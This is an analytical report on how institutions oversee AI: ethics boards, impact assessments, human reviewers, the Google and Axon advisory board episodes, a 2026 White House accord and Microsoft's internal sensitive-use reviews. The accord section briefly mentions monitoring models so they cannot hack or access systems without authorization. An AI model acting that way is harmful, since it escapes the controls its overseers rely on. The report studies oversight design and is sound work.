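# AI ethics boards, impact reviews and human oversight in institutions: how they are designed and how they are measured

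## Ethics boards, impact assessments and human reviewers: what each does

Institutions that use artificial intelligence supervise it mainly through ethics boards, impact assessments and human reviewers. An AI ethics board is a standing group, inside or outside an institution, that reviews AI projects or policies and either advises or decides on them. An impact assessment is a structured document that describes a system's purpose, its likely harms and the safeguards against them. Staff write it before the system goes into use and update it later. Human reviewers check the system's outputs and can override them by rejecting or changing them. An institution may also keep an inventory, which is a list of the AI systems it uses or plans to use. A hospital or a ministry is typically a deployer, which means it uses a system that another organisation built. A technology company may be both builder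 and deployer.

These controls act at different times, and the people who run them have different views of the same system. An invented example shows the differences.

### A benefits tool from inventory to monitoring

Suppose a regional benefits office buys a tool that ranks applications for hardship payments. The tool uses each form and its attachments to estimate how urgent and how well supported the claim is. Caseworkers decide each claim themselves, starting at the top of the ranking, so an application near the bottom may wait two months.

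At least four things could go wrong. A cleaner with two employers sends payslips that do not match her declared income, and the tool treats the mismatch as a sign of a weak claim. The tool ranks people paid in cash low as a group, because few of them succeeded in the past cases the supplier used to train it. The eligibility rules change in April, but the tool keeps ranking claims by the old ones. A short-staffed manager starts closing the bottom tenth of the queue without reading the claims.

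The office begins with an inventory entry that records what the tool is for, who supplies it and who is responsible for it. The later controls start from this entry, although the entry itself prevents none of these harms. If the ranking had arrived as a feature in a routine update of the office's case-management software, staff might never have thought of it as an AI system, and then nobody would have assessed it.

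Next, a short questionnaire sorts the tool by risk, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns against rating the risk low just because a caseworker decides every claim. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume automation and supervise the system as if it acted alone. The questionnaire protects applicants only by sending the tool on to fuller review, so one careless answer can let it skip both the impact assessment and the ethics board.

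The impact assessment is the office's best chance to help the cash earners. The project team can run the tool on last year's applications, compare the results for different groups, and change whatever causes the gap. It can also add a safeguard for the cleaner. The EDPS gives an example close to her case, in which a welfare eligibility system should recognise files that do not fit its criteria, such as income records that conflict with declared income, and pass them to a person. It adds that deployers often wrongly assume systems will do this automatically, when many have no way to hand a case over. The assessment misses whatever the team did not think of or had no data on. For example, last year's files do not include people who never applied or reflect the April rule change, which has not happened yet.

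The board reads the assessment and can ask whether the office should rank hardship claims at all, a question the project team has little reason to ask itself. It can refuse the project, send it back or attach conditions. For example, it could require that no application wait longer than three weeks, whatever its rank. This would limit the damage from every kind of misranking, including kinds that nobody foresaw. But the board works from a file about the tool and sees no applications, so it will learn of the manager's shortcut only if somebody reports it.

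Release is the office's last chance to avoid harm altogether. Whoever signs off should check that the team has met the board's conditions and trained the caseworkers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient and it should not go into production yet. On that view, the office cannot excuse a poor ranking by promising that caseworkers will correct it.

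Once the tool is running, caseworkers see individual applications and can correct its mistake about the cleaner if they open her file in time. With a ranking tool, the most harmful errors are at the bottom of the queue, which staff reach last. A caseworker with thirty files a day also can't easily notice that cash earners rank low as a group, because each placement looks plausible on its own. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. One of the seminar's working groups drew the same distinction for software that matches applicants to jobs, between individual risks and aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. It concluded that overseers need to review single matches and also track how the algorithm performs overall.

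Monitoring supplies that overall view. Weekly figures on who waits how long could expose the low ranking of cash earners, the stale rules after April and a sudden rise in unread closures. The EDPS checklist proposes auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for instance 10 per cent, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also calls for appeals that affected people can use, and for staff to have the authority to halt the whole system without reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. These measures all come after the fact, so some people will already have waited by the time the figures change, and applicants who gave up may not appear in the figures at all. Monitoring results should feed back into the earlier steps. Every update of the tool is also a reason to review the oversight arrangements, since a change in the system's logic can make the caseworkers' training obsolete.

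### In the loop and on the loop

Caseworkers can take part in this chain in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide each case before the system's output takes effect. For example, a caseworker might have to confirm every application's place before the office finalizes the queue. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, the tool might reorder the queue overnight while a supervisor watches a dashboard with a button to freeze it.

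A reviewer who must approve every case can in principle stop any single error, but each case takes up someone's time. A supervisor on the loop can cover far more cases, though an error takes effect unless the supervisor notices it and acts quickly. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output reaches anyone.

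Some designs mix the two arrangements. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set holds a single answer, and a person picks one if it holds several. For certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

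Definitions of "human in the loop" vary, and institutions can benefit from the vagueness. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, uses the phrase strictly, to mean that a person validates or corrects the output before anything happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise reserves "on the loop" for supervisors who intervene only when necessary. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply "in the loop" to any design that builds in human oversight, intervention or collaboration at strategic points. The handbook page *Human Agency and Oversight* extends "on the loop" to cover intervention during system design, and notes that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. An announcement that a system has "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it is clear whether a person must review the output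 before it is used.

A system that waits for a person to act may still lack human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a person who routinely applies automatic profiles, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement.

### Five choices in designing a board

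In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) divided board design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They wrote for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, partly in response to the failure of outside boards at Google and Axon. They asked how each option would affect a board's ability to reduce risks to society. They based their answers on argument and a handful of existing boards, and did not compare the harm that followed under different designs.

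The responsibilities they consider range widely. A board might:

- advise the company's directors, for example on research priorities or partnerships
- oversee the release of models and the publication of research
- support risk assessments of particular systems
- review the company's risk management as a whole
- interpret its ethics principles
- serve as a contact for whistleblowers

Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points at which to intervene. They also warn that if a board does too much of the assessment, other teams may rely on it and check less carefully themselves, which is a particular problem if the board has time only for a quick review. They think clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce this risk.

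An ethics board can take two main legal forms: an external board, which is a separate legal entity with a contract with the company, or an internal board, whose members are employees. An external board is more independent and its contract can bind the company, though few companies may want to be bound, and outsiders are slow to learn how the company works. Members of an internal board get information more easily, but management can disband the board at will, and members have less protection if they object to something profitable. An external board can also have a more complex structure. For example, Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts the members of the Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

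Membership covers who appoints members, how they leave, how many there are, and their expertise, hours and pay. Most of the boards in the study had between 10 and 20 members, and none of the external ones seemed to require full-time work. Schuett and colleagues consider the first appointments especially important because a bad choice can make the whole board fail. They also argue that a company should never be able to remove members for what they decide.

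A board's ability to act depends partly on procedural rules, such as the size of the majority, the quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid vote) and who may call a meeting. If the required majority or quorum is too high, the board tends not to act, and if only the company can convene it, it cannot respond to an emergency. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only board the study found whose decisions bind the company. Even a binding contract has limits, since a company that ignores its board faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. A board without binding powers can still use publicity, and its members can resign.

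An ethics board's resources are money, information and access to outside experts. A company that pays its board directly can use the money to pressure it, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as Meta's payment to the trust several years in advance. Information is harder to get. Management may withhold it, delay it or hide it in long documents, while whistleblowers may exaggerate problems, so the board has to compare several sources.

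For the benefits office, the most important choice is probably what information the board receives. If the board sees the monthly waiting times as well as the original assessment, it has some chance of noticing that the cash earners are still at the bottom. Schuett and colleagues say only that most boards support or duplicate work that other parts of a company already do, and are worth having as an extra layer of defence where the stakes are high.

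### What a reviewer needs

The Dagstuhl seminar also produced a framework for people who monitor AI systems in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that the institution has assigned the role and trained someone for it, so a caseworker who spots a mistake by chance doesn't count as oversight. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

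Its conditions for effectiveness build on Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, and self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Fitting intentions here means wanting to reduce the risk. A button that records a caseworker's disagreement but doesn't change the queue would not give the caseworker causal power. Gaube and colleagues turn these ideas into five practical preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention. The failures in the last column come from the invented benefits office.

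| Precondition | Question | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the reviewer have the right information? | The screen shows the cleaner's rank but not her payslips |
| Information detection | Can the reviewer notice the relevant signs? | The warning about her income is one of a dozen on the page |
| Information interpretation | Does the reviewer read them correctly? | The caseworker takes two employers for concealed income |
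| Oversight capability | Is the reviewer able to act, with the authority, skill and will to do so? | Only a team leader may move a file |
| Intervention feasibility | Is the action available and practical here? | Moving a file takes twenty minutes and the daily target is thirty files |

The framework divides oversight into several layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, as the caseworkers do. Systemic oversight looks at patterns over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down who does what revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore help identify gaps in an oversight plan, but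 the exercise did not test whether filling it in leads to fewer harms.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes most of these preconditions harder to meet. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology* and cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Reviewers defer partly because they trust the system's apparent expertise, especially with complex data, and partly because they fear having to answer for overriding a system that later proves right. People who trust the system too little or are overconfident can make the opposite error and override correct outputs.

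The remedies are less well established than the problem. The EDPS checklist recommends training on automation bias, confidence scores next to each output, limits on workload, and occasional tests of how staff decide without the system. Sterz and colleagues found the evidence on training and confidence scores inconsistent, but they also cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. They repeat earlier critics' point that institutions often buy such systems to improve on human judgment and then appoint the same humans to supervise them.

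### What an institution can count

An institution can measure four things to assess its controls. Activity is the work the controls generate, such as board meetings, finished assessments and policy updates. Coverage is the share of systems requiring review that have been reviewed. Reviewers' behaviour is what people do with a system's outputs, including how often they override them and how many errors they catch. Outcomes are what happens to the people the system affects, such as how many eligible applicants wait too long for their money.

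The EDPS checklist gives two example indicators, error detection rate and override frequency. Both describe reviewers' behaviour, whereas Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by outcomes. The benefits office could report a full inventory, a board that acted on time and a reasonable number of overrides in a year when cash earners waited longest.

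## Outside ethics boards at Google and Axon

Google and Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, both had outside AI boards that could only advise. Google set up its council in 2019 and closed it nine days later because of a dispute over who was on it, before it had advised on anything. Axon's ethics board gave the company plenty of advice over several years, until most of its members resigned in June 2022 because Axon had announced a product without consulting them.

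### Google's council

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. Google had published its AI Principles, an ethical charter for its research and products, nine months earlier and already had internal procedures for applying them. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would consider some of the hardest questions that arose under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members would serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

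Five of the eight members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the computer scientists De Kai and Joanna Bryson, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a technology company working in energy and defence; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

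The council had very little leverage. Google chose the members and did not promise to follow their advice or reply to it. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) described an independent body that would review the company's projects and plans. That is a much bigger job than the one in Walker's post, and the council could have done little of it in four meetings.

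The loudest objections, though, were to individual board members. Google employees petitioned the company to remove James because of her public statements on transgender rights and immigration. Acquisti announced that he would not serve. Critics also questioned the choice of Gibbens, since Google staff had protested the company's work on military drones the year before.

The staff's complaint about James was directly relevant to the council's work. Google wanted advice on fairness, and the petitioners thought her record made her a poor judge of fairness towards the people she had spoken against. But Google had also sought disagreement. According to a post published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2019), a health-law centre at Harvard, the company wanted outsiders to "stress test" a policy it had written internally. It looked for people from a broad range of backgrounds who knew things its own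 staff did not, and who would criticise bluntly but also listen and change their minds. The post expresses regret at the council's end, partly because technology companies can't just wait for legislators to settle such questions.

On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". Google said it would start over and find other ways of getting outside opinions. The note mentions neither James nor the petition, so Google never publicly took a position on whether the objection to her was right.

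Google's council fits Schuett and colleagues' warning that one bad early appointment can cause a whole board to fail, though the warning is partly based on this case. Google announced the eight members as a settled list, so most staff and outsiders could not object until the appointments were public. By then Google could either keep James and lose other members, or drop her and appear to be screening advisers for their politics. Consulting people on the names beforehand might have avoided that choice, but it would not have given the council more influence over Google's products.

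### What Axon's board achieved

Axon's board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) and Fortune (2022) both give that number, and it matches the number of votes cast on the drone project. The board reviewed products Axon already sold and those it was still considering, so members could object to a new product before the company had spent much money on it or signed up customers.

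The fullest account of the board's influence comes from the nine members who resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they credited the board with several of Axon's decisions:

- keeping facial recognition out of all its products
- withdrawing a new tool that collected data from social media sites
- supporting legislation to control the use of licence-plate readers
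- setting up a Community Advisory Coalition, through which community leaders could comment on its products

In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so. This probably affected many people, because police forces across the United States wear the company's cameras. But Axon remained free to reverse the decision, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that match faces against a watch list.

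The members had an obvious interest in showing that their years on the board had been worthwhile, but they published this list while denouncing the company, when they had little reason to flatter it. They also wrote that Axon had rejected some of their earlier advice. They did not count acceptances or refusals, so the share of their advice that Axon followed is unknown.

### The vote and the announcement

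The board spent more than a year on Project ION, Axon's proposal for drones armed with Tasers. The version it voted on was a narrow pilot study in which police would use the drone only where it might save a life by sparing an officer from firing a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 to recommend against the pilot. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had begun work on a public report about the proposal.

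A few weeks later, on 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a very different plan, to install Taser drones in schools and other public places. He announced it shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones would be installed in advance, like fire sprinklers, ready for an attack. Cameras would stream live video, and AI-powered surveillance would help activate the drones. If the Taser failed to stop the attacker, the drone could ram them.

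The board therefore voted before the announcement, but on a more cautious version of the plan. Axon lost that vote and then publicly committed itself to a far more ambitious version that the board had not reviewed. The Markup reported that the board had never considered using the drones to stop mass shootings. The new plan also relied on constant real-time surveillance, which the board had warned against for years. Members heard about the announcement shortly beforehand and pleaded with the company to pull back.

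Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate, arguing that people discussing school safety needed to hear the idea (PBS, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). But Barry Friedman, one of the members who resigned, told reporters that what Smith called a necessary public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

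The nine members published their resignations on Monday 6 June. They accepted that their role was advisory, but wrote that Axon had bypassed its own commitment to consult them. Only eight members had opposed the pilot, so if all twelve voted, at least one of the nine who resigned had been willing to let Axon test an armed drone. This suggests that being bypassed was an important reason for the resignations.

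The resignations probably added to the pressure on Axon to pause the project, but the order of events doesn't show whether it would have paused without them. The PBS headline places the halt after the resignations. The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers* puts Smith's decision three days after the announcement, which would be Sunday 5 June, the day before the resignation statement. Smith's statement already called it "unfortunate" that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he apparently knew they were leaving when he paused the work. But board members and other people had been criticising the plan in public since the day after the announcement.

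### Resignation as a sanction

Google's council lacked legitimacy, because too many people rejected its membership for it to start work. Axon's board had worked for years, but it lacked the authority to stop the company from disregarding it. A better appointment process could have helped Google but would not have prevented the dispute at Axon. A binding contract, of the kind Meta has with its Oversight Board, might have held Axon to its promise to consult, though it wouldn't have made James acceptable to Google's staff.

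The best argument for an advisory board is that its members can resign and explain why. An employee who objects to a product may lose a salary and often can't discuss unreleased plans. Axon's outside advisers had other careers, and they could tell the public that they had voted against a much milder drone project and that the company had skipped a consultation it had promised. Without them, the public would have heard Smith's proposal but might not have known how Axon had treated its reviewers. The nine also thought their access had been useful to legislators, police agencies and activists, who otherwise learn about police technology only once a company is selling it.

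Critics of such boards argue that they lend a company credibility and get no power in return. A city council choosing body cameras may be reassured that independent experts have reviewed Axon's products, without knowing how often Axon overruled them. MIT Technology Review similarly described Google as hoping that its council would help it avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble. A company can get some of that benefit just by announcing respected names. If the company then ignores the members and they stay, their presence may make it look more careful than it is.

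Resignation also has practical limits. A member can resign only once and then loses access to the company's plans. Resigning works best when the product is conspicuous and the public has an obvious objection to it, as with an armed drone in a school. A mass resignation over the error rate of a licence-plate reader would probably get much less attention. Resignations tend to come late. Axon's members resigned only after pleading with the company in private, and the prospect of losing them did not stop the announcement.

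On this evidence, a public resignation can make it harder for a company to continue a project, but it does less to change the company's general direction. Axon bought a maker of military drones in 2023, The Markup reported.

### What the companies used afterwards

Google went back to internal review and consulted outsiders as needed. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes a process for reviewing products and services, gives two worked cases, and reports that the company regularly sought feedback from external experts, policymakers and civil society. Having no permanent members avoids a public fight over membership, but it also means that no outside group has a standing right to see a project and no member can alert the public by resigning.

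Axon kept the advisory model. Smith promised to continue seeking "diverse perspectives to challenge our thinking", and the company has since set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, also made up of outsiders. The council has the same weakness as the old board, because Axon can proceed without its agreement.

### The White House accord of 2026

Google has since accepted another form of oversight, at least on paper. On 29 September 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

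Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking or otherwise accessing systems without authorization. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the other three layers and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

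A committee of directors differs from an ethics board, though people often call both "the board". Directors are legally responsible for running the company, and their committee can instruct management, while outside advisers could only recommend. But directors owe their duties to the company, so they are less free to campaign against its products.

| | Axon's former ethics board | The accord's board committee |
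|---|---|---|
| Members | Outside experts and activists | Independent directors of the company |
| Main question | Should Axon develop this product, and on what conditions? | Do the safety controls work, and has management fixed known problems? |
| Information | Proposals and plans from Axon | Reports from an internal team and an outside auditor |
| Main leverage | Public criticism and resignation | Authority over management |

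An armed drone could pass every check in the right-hand column if its software worked as its designers intended and nobody could hack it. The auditor would then have no reason to object to schools installing it. Similarly, the accord does not name facial recognition or fairness, the subjects Google gave its council in 2019, as risks. Its drafters were concerned mainly with what powerful models might do if their safeguards failed.

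For those risks, the outside auditor may be the most valuable addition. Axon's advisers depended on the company to bring them its plans, whereas an auditor with proper access could test the controls directly. How much the auditor can achieve will depend on details the accord largely leaves open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The signatories will instead meet regularly to agree on standards, so the companies under audit will help decide what the audits cover. Crowell & Moring says these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

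A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty under it. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. For now, the main sanction is embarrassment, as it was at Axon. The accord creates no group of outside advisers who could embarrass a company by resigning, although an auditor might refuse to continue.

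### How many company boards oversee AI

Before the accord, many large American companies had begun to give directors responsibility for AI. The accounting firm EY (2025) studied the annual filings of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 48 per cent of them disclosed that their board's oversight included AI, up from 16 per cent in 2024. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that the share that had assigned AI to at least one board committee rose from 11 to 40 per cent.

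The choice of committee seems to make some difference. Many companies use the audit committee, which already supervises the accounts. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that companies described the work in more detail when they gave it to another committee, such as technology or nominating and governance, and that those committees were more likely to have the duty written into their charters. These findings don't show whether those committees ask harder questions.

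These are all counts of what companies chose to disclose. A company could move from one column to the other by adding a sentence to its annual filing, with no change in what its directors do. Investors' interest in AI and company lawyers' concern about risk both gave companies a reason to add such sentences. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) found that the share of companies in that index disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025. Companies have been quicker to disclose the risk than to disclose that anyone on the board is responsible for overseeing it, although the two studies cover different groups of companies.

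PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) polled about 600 directors of US public companies, who identified AI as the leading gap in their boards' capabilities. Among those who wanted to replace a colleague, 39 per cent cited insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Yet only 27 per cent of directors rated specialised expertise, in AI or in fields such as cybersecurity, as very important when choosing the next board member, while 81 per cent rated fit with the board's culture and ways of working as very important.

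## Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's board also has a committee that hears about AI, but employees review individual products. Since 2019 the company has run an internal review of what it calls sensitive uses of AI, those that could seriously affect people's life opportunities, safety or human rights. The reviewers can see a product while engineers are still building it, and they set requirements, whereas Axon's outside advisers could only make recommendations. Almost all the public information about the process comes from Microsoft.

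### What makes a use sensitive

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists three criteria, and meeting any one of them triggers a review. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with software that prioritises access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory
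- restrict people's human rights, as with computer vision in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly

Because misuse counts, a team can't avoid review just by pointing to a harmless purpose. The benefits office's ranking tool would meet the first criterion, since it affects how soon people get hardship payments. It might not have met an earlier version of the criteria, because it delays some people's payments without denying them. In that version, described in Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, the first category is limited to AI that might directly result in the denial of important services or support.

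Microsoft has separate rules for restricted uses, which are those its Office of Responsible AI places specific limits on. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company also advises customers to avoid unsupported uses, which are those the developers did not design or evaluate the system for.

### Who reports a use and who decides

The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), the company's internal rulebook for AI products, requires each team to complete an impact assessment early on and get reviewers' approval before development starts. Questions in the assessment template help the team decide whether the use is sensitive. If it is, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI, which centrally runs the company's reviews. Teams must repeat the check at least once a year. Microsoft also trains its salespeople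 to report sensitive requests from customers.

The training page describes an older version of the process. A report went first to a local "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who links colleagues with the central office. The champ gathered the facts and looked for guidance from similar past cases. If there was none, or more expertise was needed, the case went to a working group of Aether, an internal advisory committee on AI. From there it could go to the full committee and finally to Microsoft's senior leadership, who decided novel, high-impact cases.

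A permanent team now does much of this work. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team whose members include engineers, lawyers and social scientists. A panel of colleagues with expertise in fields such as human rights and privacy supports the team. The team's reviews result in requirements that often go beyond the Standard.

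The release chapter of the 2026 report does not identify who can now refuse a project outright. Under the older process, the working group could decline to support a use, and senior leaders made the final decision on the hardest cases. Under the 2022 Standard, if a system failed its own release criteria for human oversight, the team had to agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until the team could close it. The Office of Responsible AI had to take part if the use was sensitive, but the Standard did not state that the release had to be delayed.

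### The executive council and the directors

The Responsible AI Council is above the reviewers and meets quarterly. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council. The other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business, each accountable for their own group's compliance. The council oversees the company's progress on its commitments. With more than 110 sensitive-use cases a quarter, it could examine only a few closely.

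The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and ask for its guidance. This gives directors an overview of the programme and a chance to raise AI risks when they discuss strategy.

### A police request for facial recognition

Microsoft's training page describes one case from its submission to the conditions that resulted. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses through the central reporting tool. The champ assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer, and they escalated all three uses to the Aether working group.

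The working group decided each use separately. It would not support the traffic stops because it thought neither the technology nor its safeguards were mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. A mistaken match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and the training page cites studies in which such systems misidentified women and minorities more often.

The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on several conditions. The system's design had to keep people in appropriate control, and Microsoft and the customer had to exchange feedback. The customer also had to train the system's users and come back to Microsoft before deploying it for anything else. Microsoft's account stops before the trial, so it does not show whether the prison met its conditions.

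Smith seems to have described the same case in public. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*, he says Microsoft told an agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone it pulled over that the technology was not the answer. He adds that the company agreed to supply an American prison, where the setting was more limited. According to the training page, however, Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer decided to drop the traffic stops. Someone tallying outcomes could therefore record this case as a refusal, a withdrawal or an approval with changes.

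In more recent cases, reviewers have attached conditions to Microsoft's own products. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, and reviewers identified a risk that its drafts would include findings the report did not support. To meet their requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Microsoft first tested the tool with over 100 radiologists on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft presents these acceptance rates as a good result, and they may be, but they could also reflect radiologists trusting the tool too much. The case study gives no error rate that would help distinguish between these explanations.

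Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that can send emails and schedule meetings by itself. The user must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they already permitted it in their original instructions, where a single sentence can be enough. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

### What the yearly totals include

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten of the latter per working day. A product such as Cowork could fall into both categories, so adding the totals might count some products twice.

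Microsoft reports three different shares of around 30 per cent. The last column below gives rough numbers, based on the rounded totals.

| Reported share | Total it belongs to | Rough number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent related to AI agents | Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews | 750 |
| More than 30 per cent related to AI agents or similar autonomy | More than 450 sensitive-use reviews | At least 135 |
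| Nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers | More than 450 sensitive-use reviews | 135 |

A custom agent for a bank would count in both sensitive-use rows. Nearly 21 per cent of the custom systems (only about 28 projects) were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10 per cent (only about 14) were for financial services.

The generative AI total has grown quickly. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 cases in calendar year 2024, a little over half the latest figure, though neither period includes the first half of 2025. The comparison is reasonable because Microsoft describes the cases in both reports as submitted for expert guidance, but what a review involves may have changed. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to direct them to the matching requirements. Some low-risk releases may therefore get a lighter review than they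 would have in 2024.

The sensitive-use figures are harder to compare. Generative AI accounted for nearly 70 per cent of cases in 2023, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and 77 per cent in 2024. Microsoft published the 2024 share without a total, and in 2026 it reported the share involving agents instead. The cumulative count suggests a rise. The company has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so the earlier years averaged very roughly 240 each.

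The release chapter does not include the number of projects that reviewers refused, changed or delayed. Its totals would be the same if reviewers had approved every project as submitted. The chapter also omits the number of projects that should have gone to review, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of Microsoft's sensitive uses the 450 cases represent.

The 2026 case studies in the report all end with a release, but they give some evidence that products change beforehand. For example, the team behind the image generator MAI-Image-1 made its filters stricter about pictures of children, and accepted that they would block some harmless images.

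Microsoft publishes a breakdown of the problems people report to it. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. It classed 28 per cent of cases as not a vulnerability and 13 per cent as harm derived from AI. The figures on sensitive-use reviews would be much more informative if Microsoft published a similar breakdown showing how many uses were refused, changed or delayed. Knowing how many of the harm cases involved products that had passed a sensitive-use review would help even more.

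### Counting changes to the Standard

A count of policy updates depends heavily on what qualifies as an update, as Microsoft's history of its Standard and the policies that supplement it show.

| Date | Change | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First version of the Standard | Putting the AI principles of 2018 into practice |
| June 2022 | Second version, which Microsoft made public | Vagueness of the first version, new research, and doubts about products such as emotion recognition |
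| 2023 | Requirements for generative AI | New risks from generative systems |
| 2024–25 | Guidance on memory, computer-use agents and other new capabilities | New products, including some that came up in sensitive-use reviews |
| 2024–25 | New rules for models and new restricted uses | The EU AI Act |
| February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, for the most capable models | Voluntary commitments that AI companies made in May 2024 |
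| Early 2026 | Revised Frontier Governance Framework | New regulation and feedback |
| 2025–26 | Re-engineered Standard | AI agents, more complex products and new laws |

The table has eight entries over seven years, or about one update a year. Only three of them are full versions of the Standard, which is one every two or three years.

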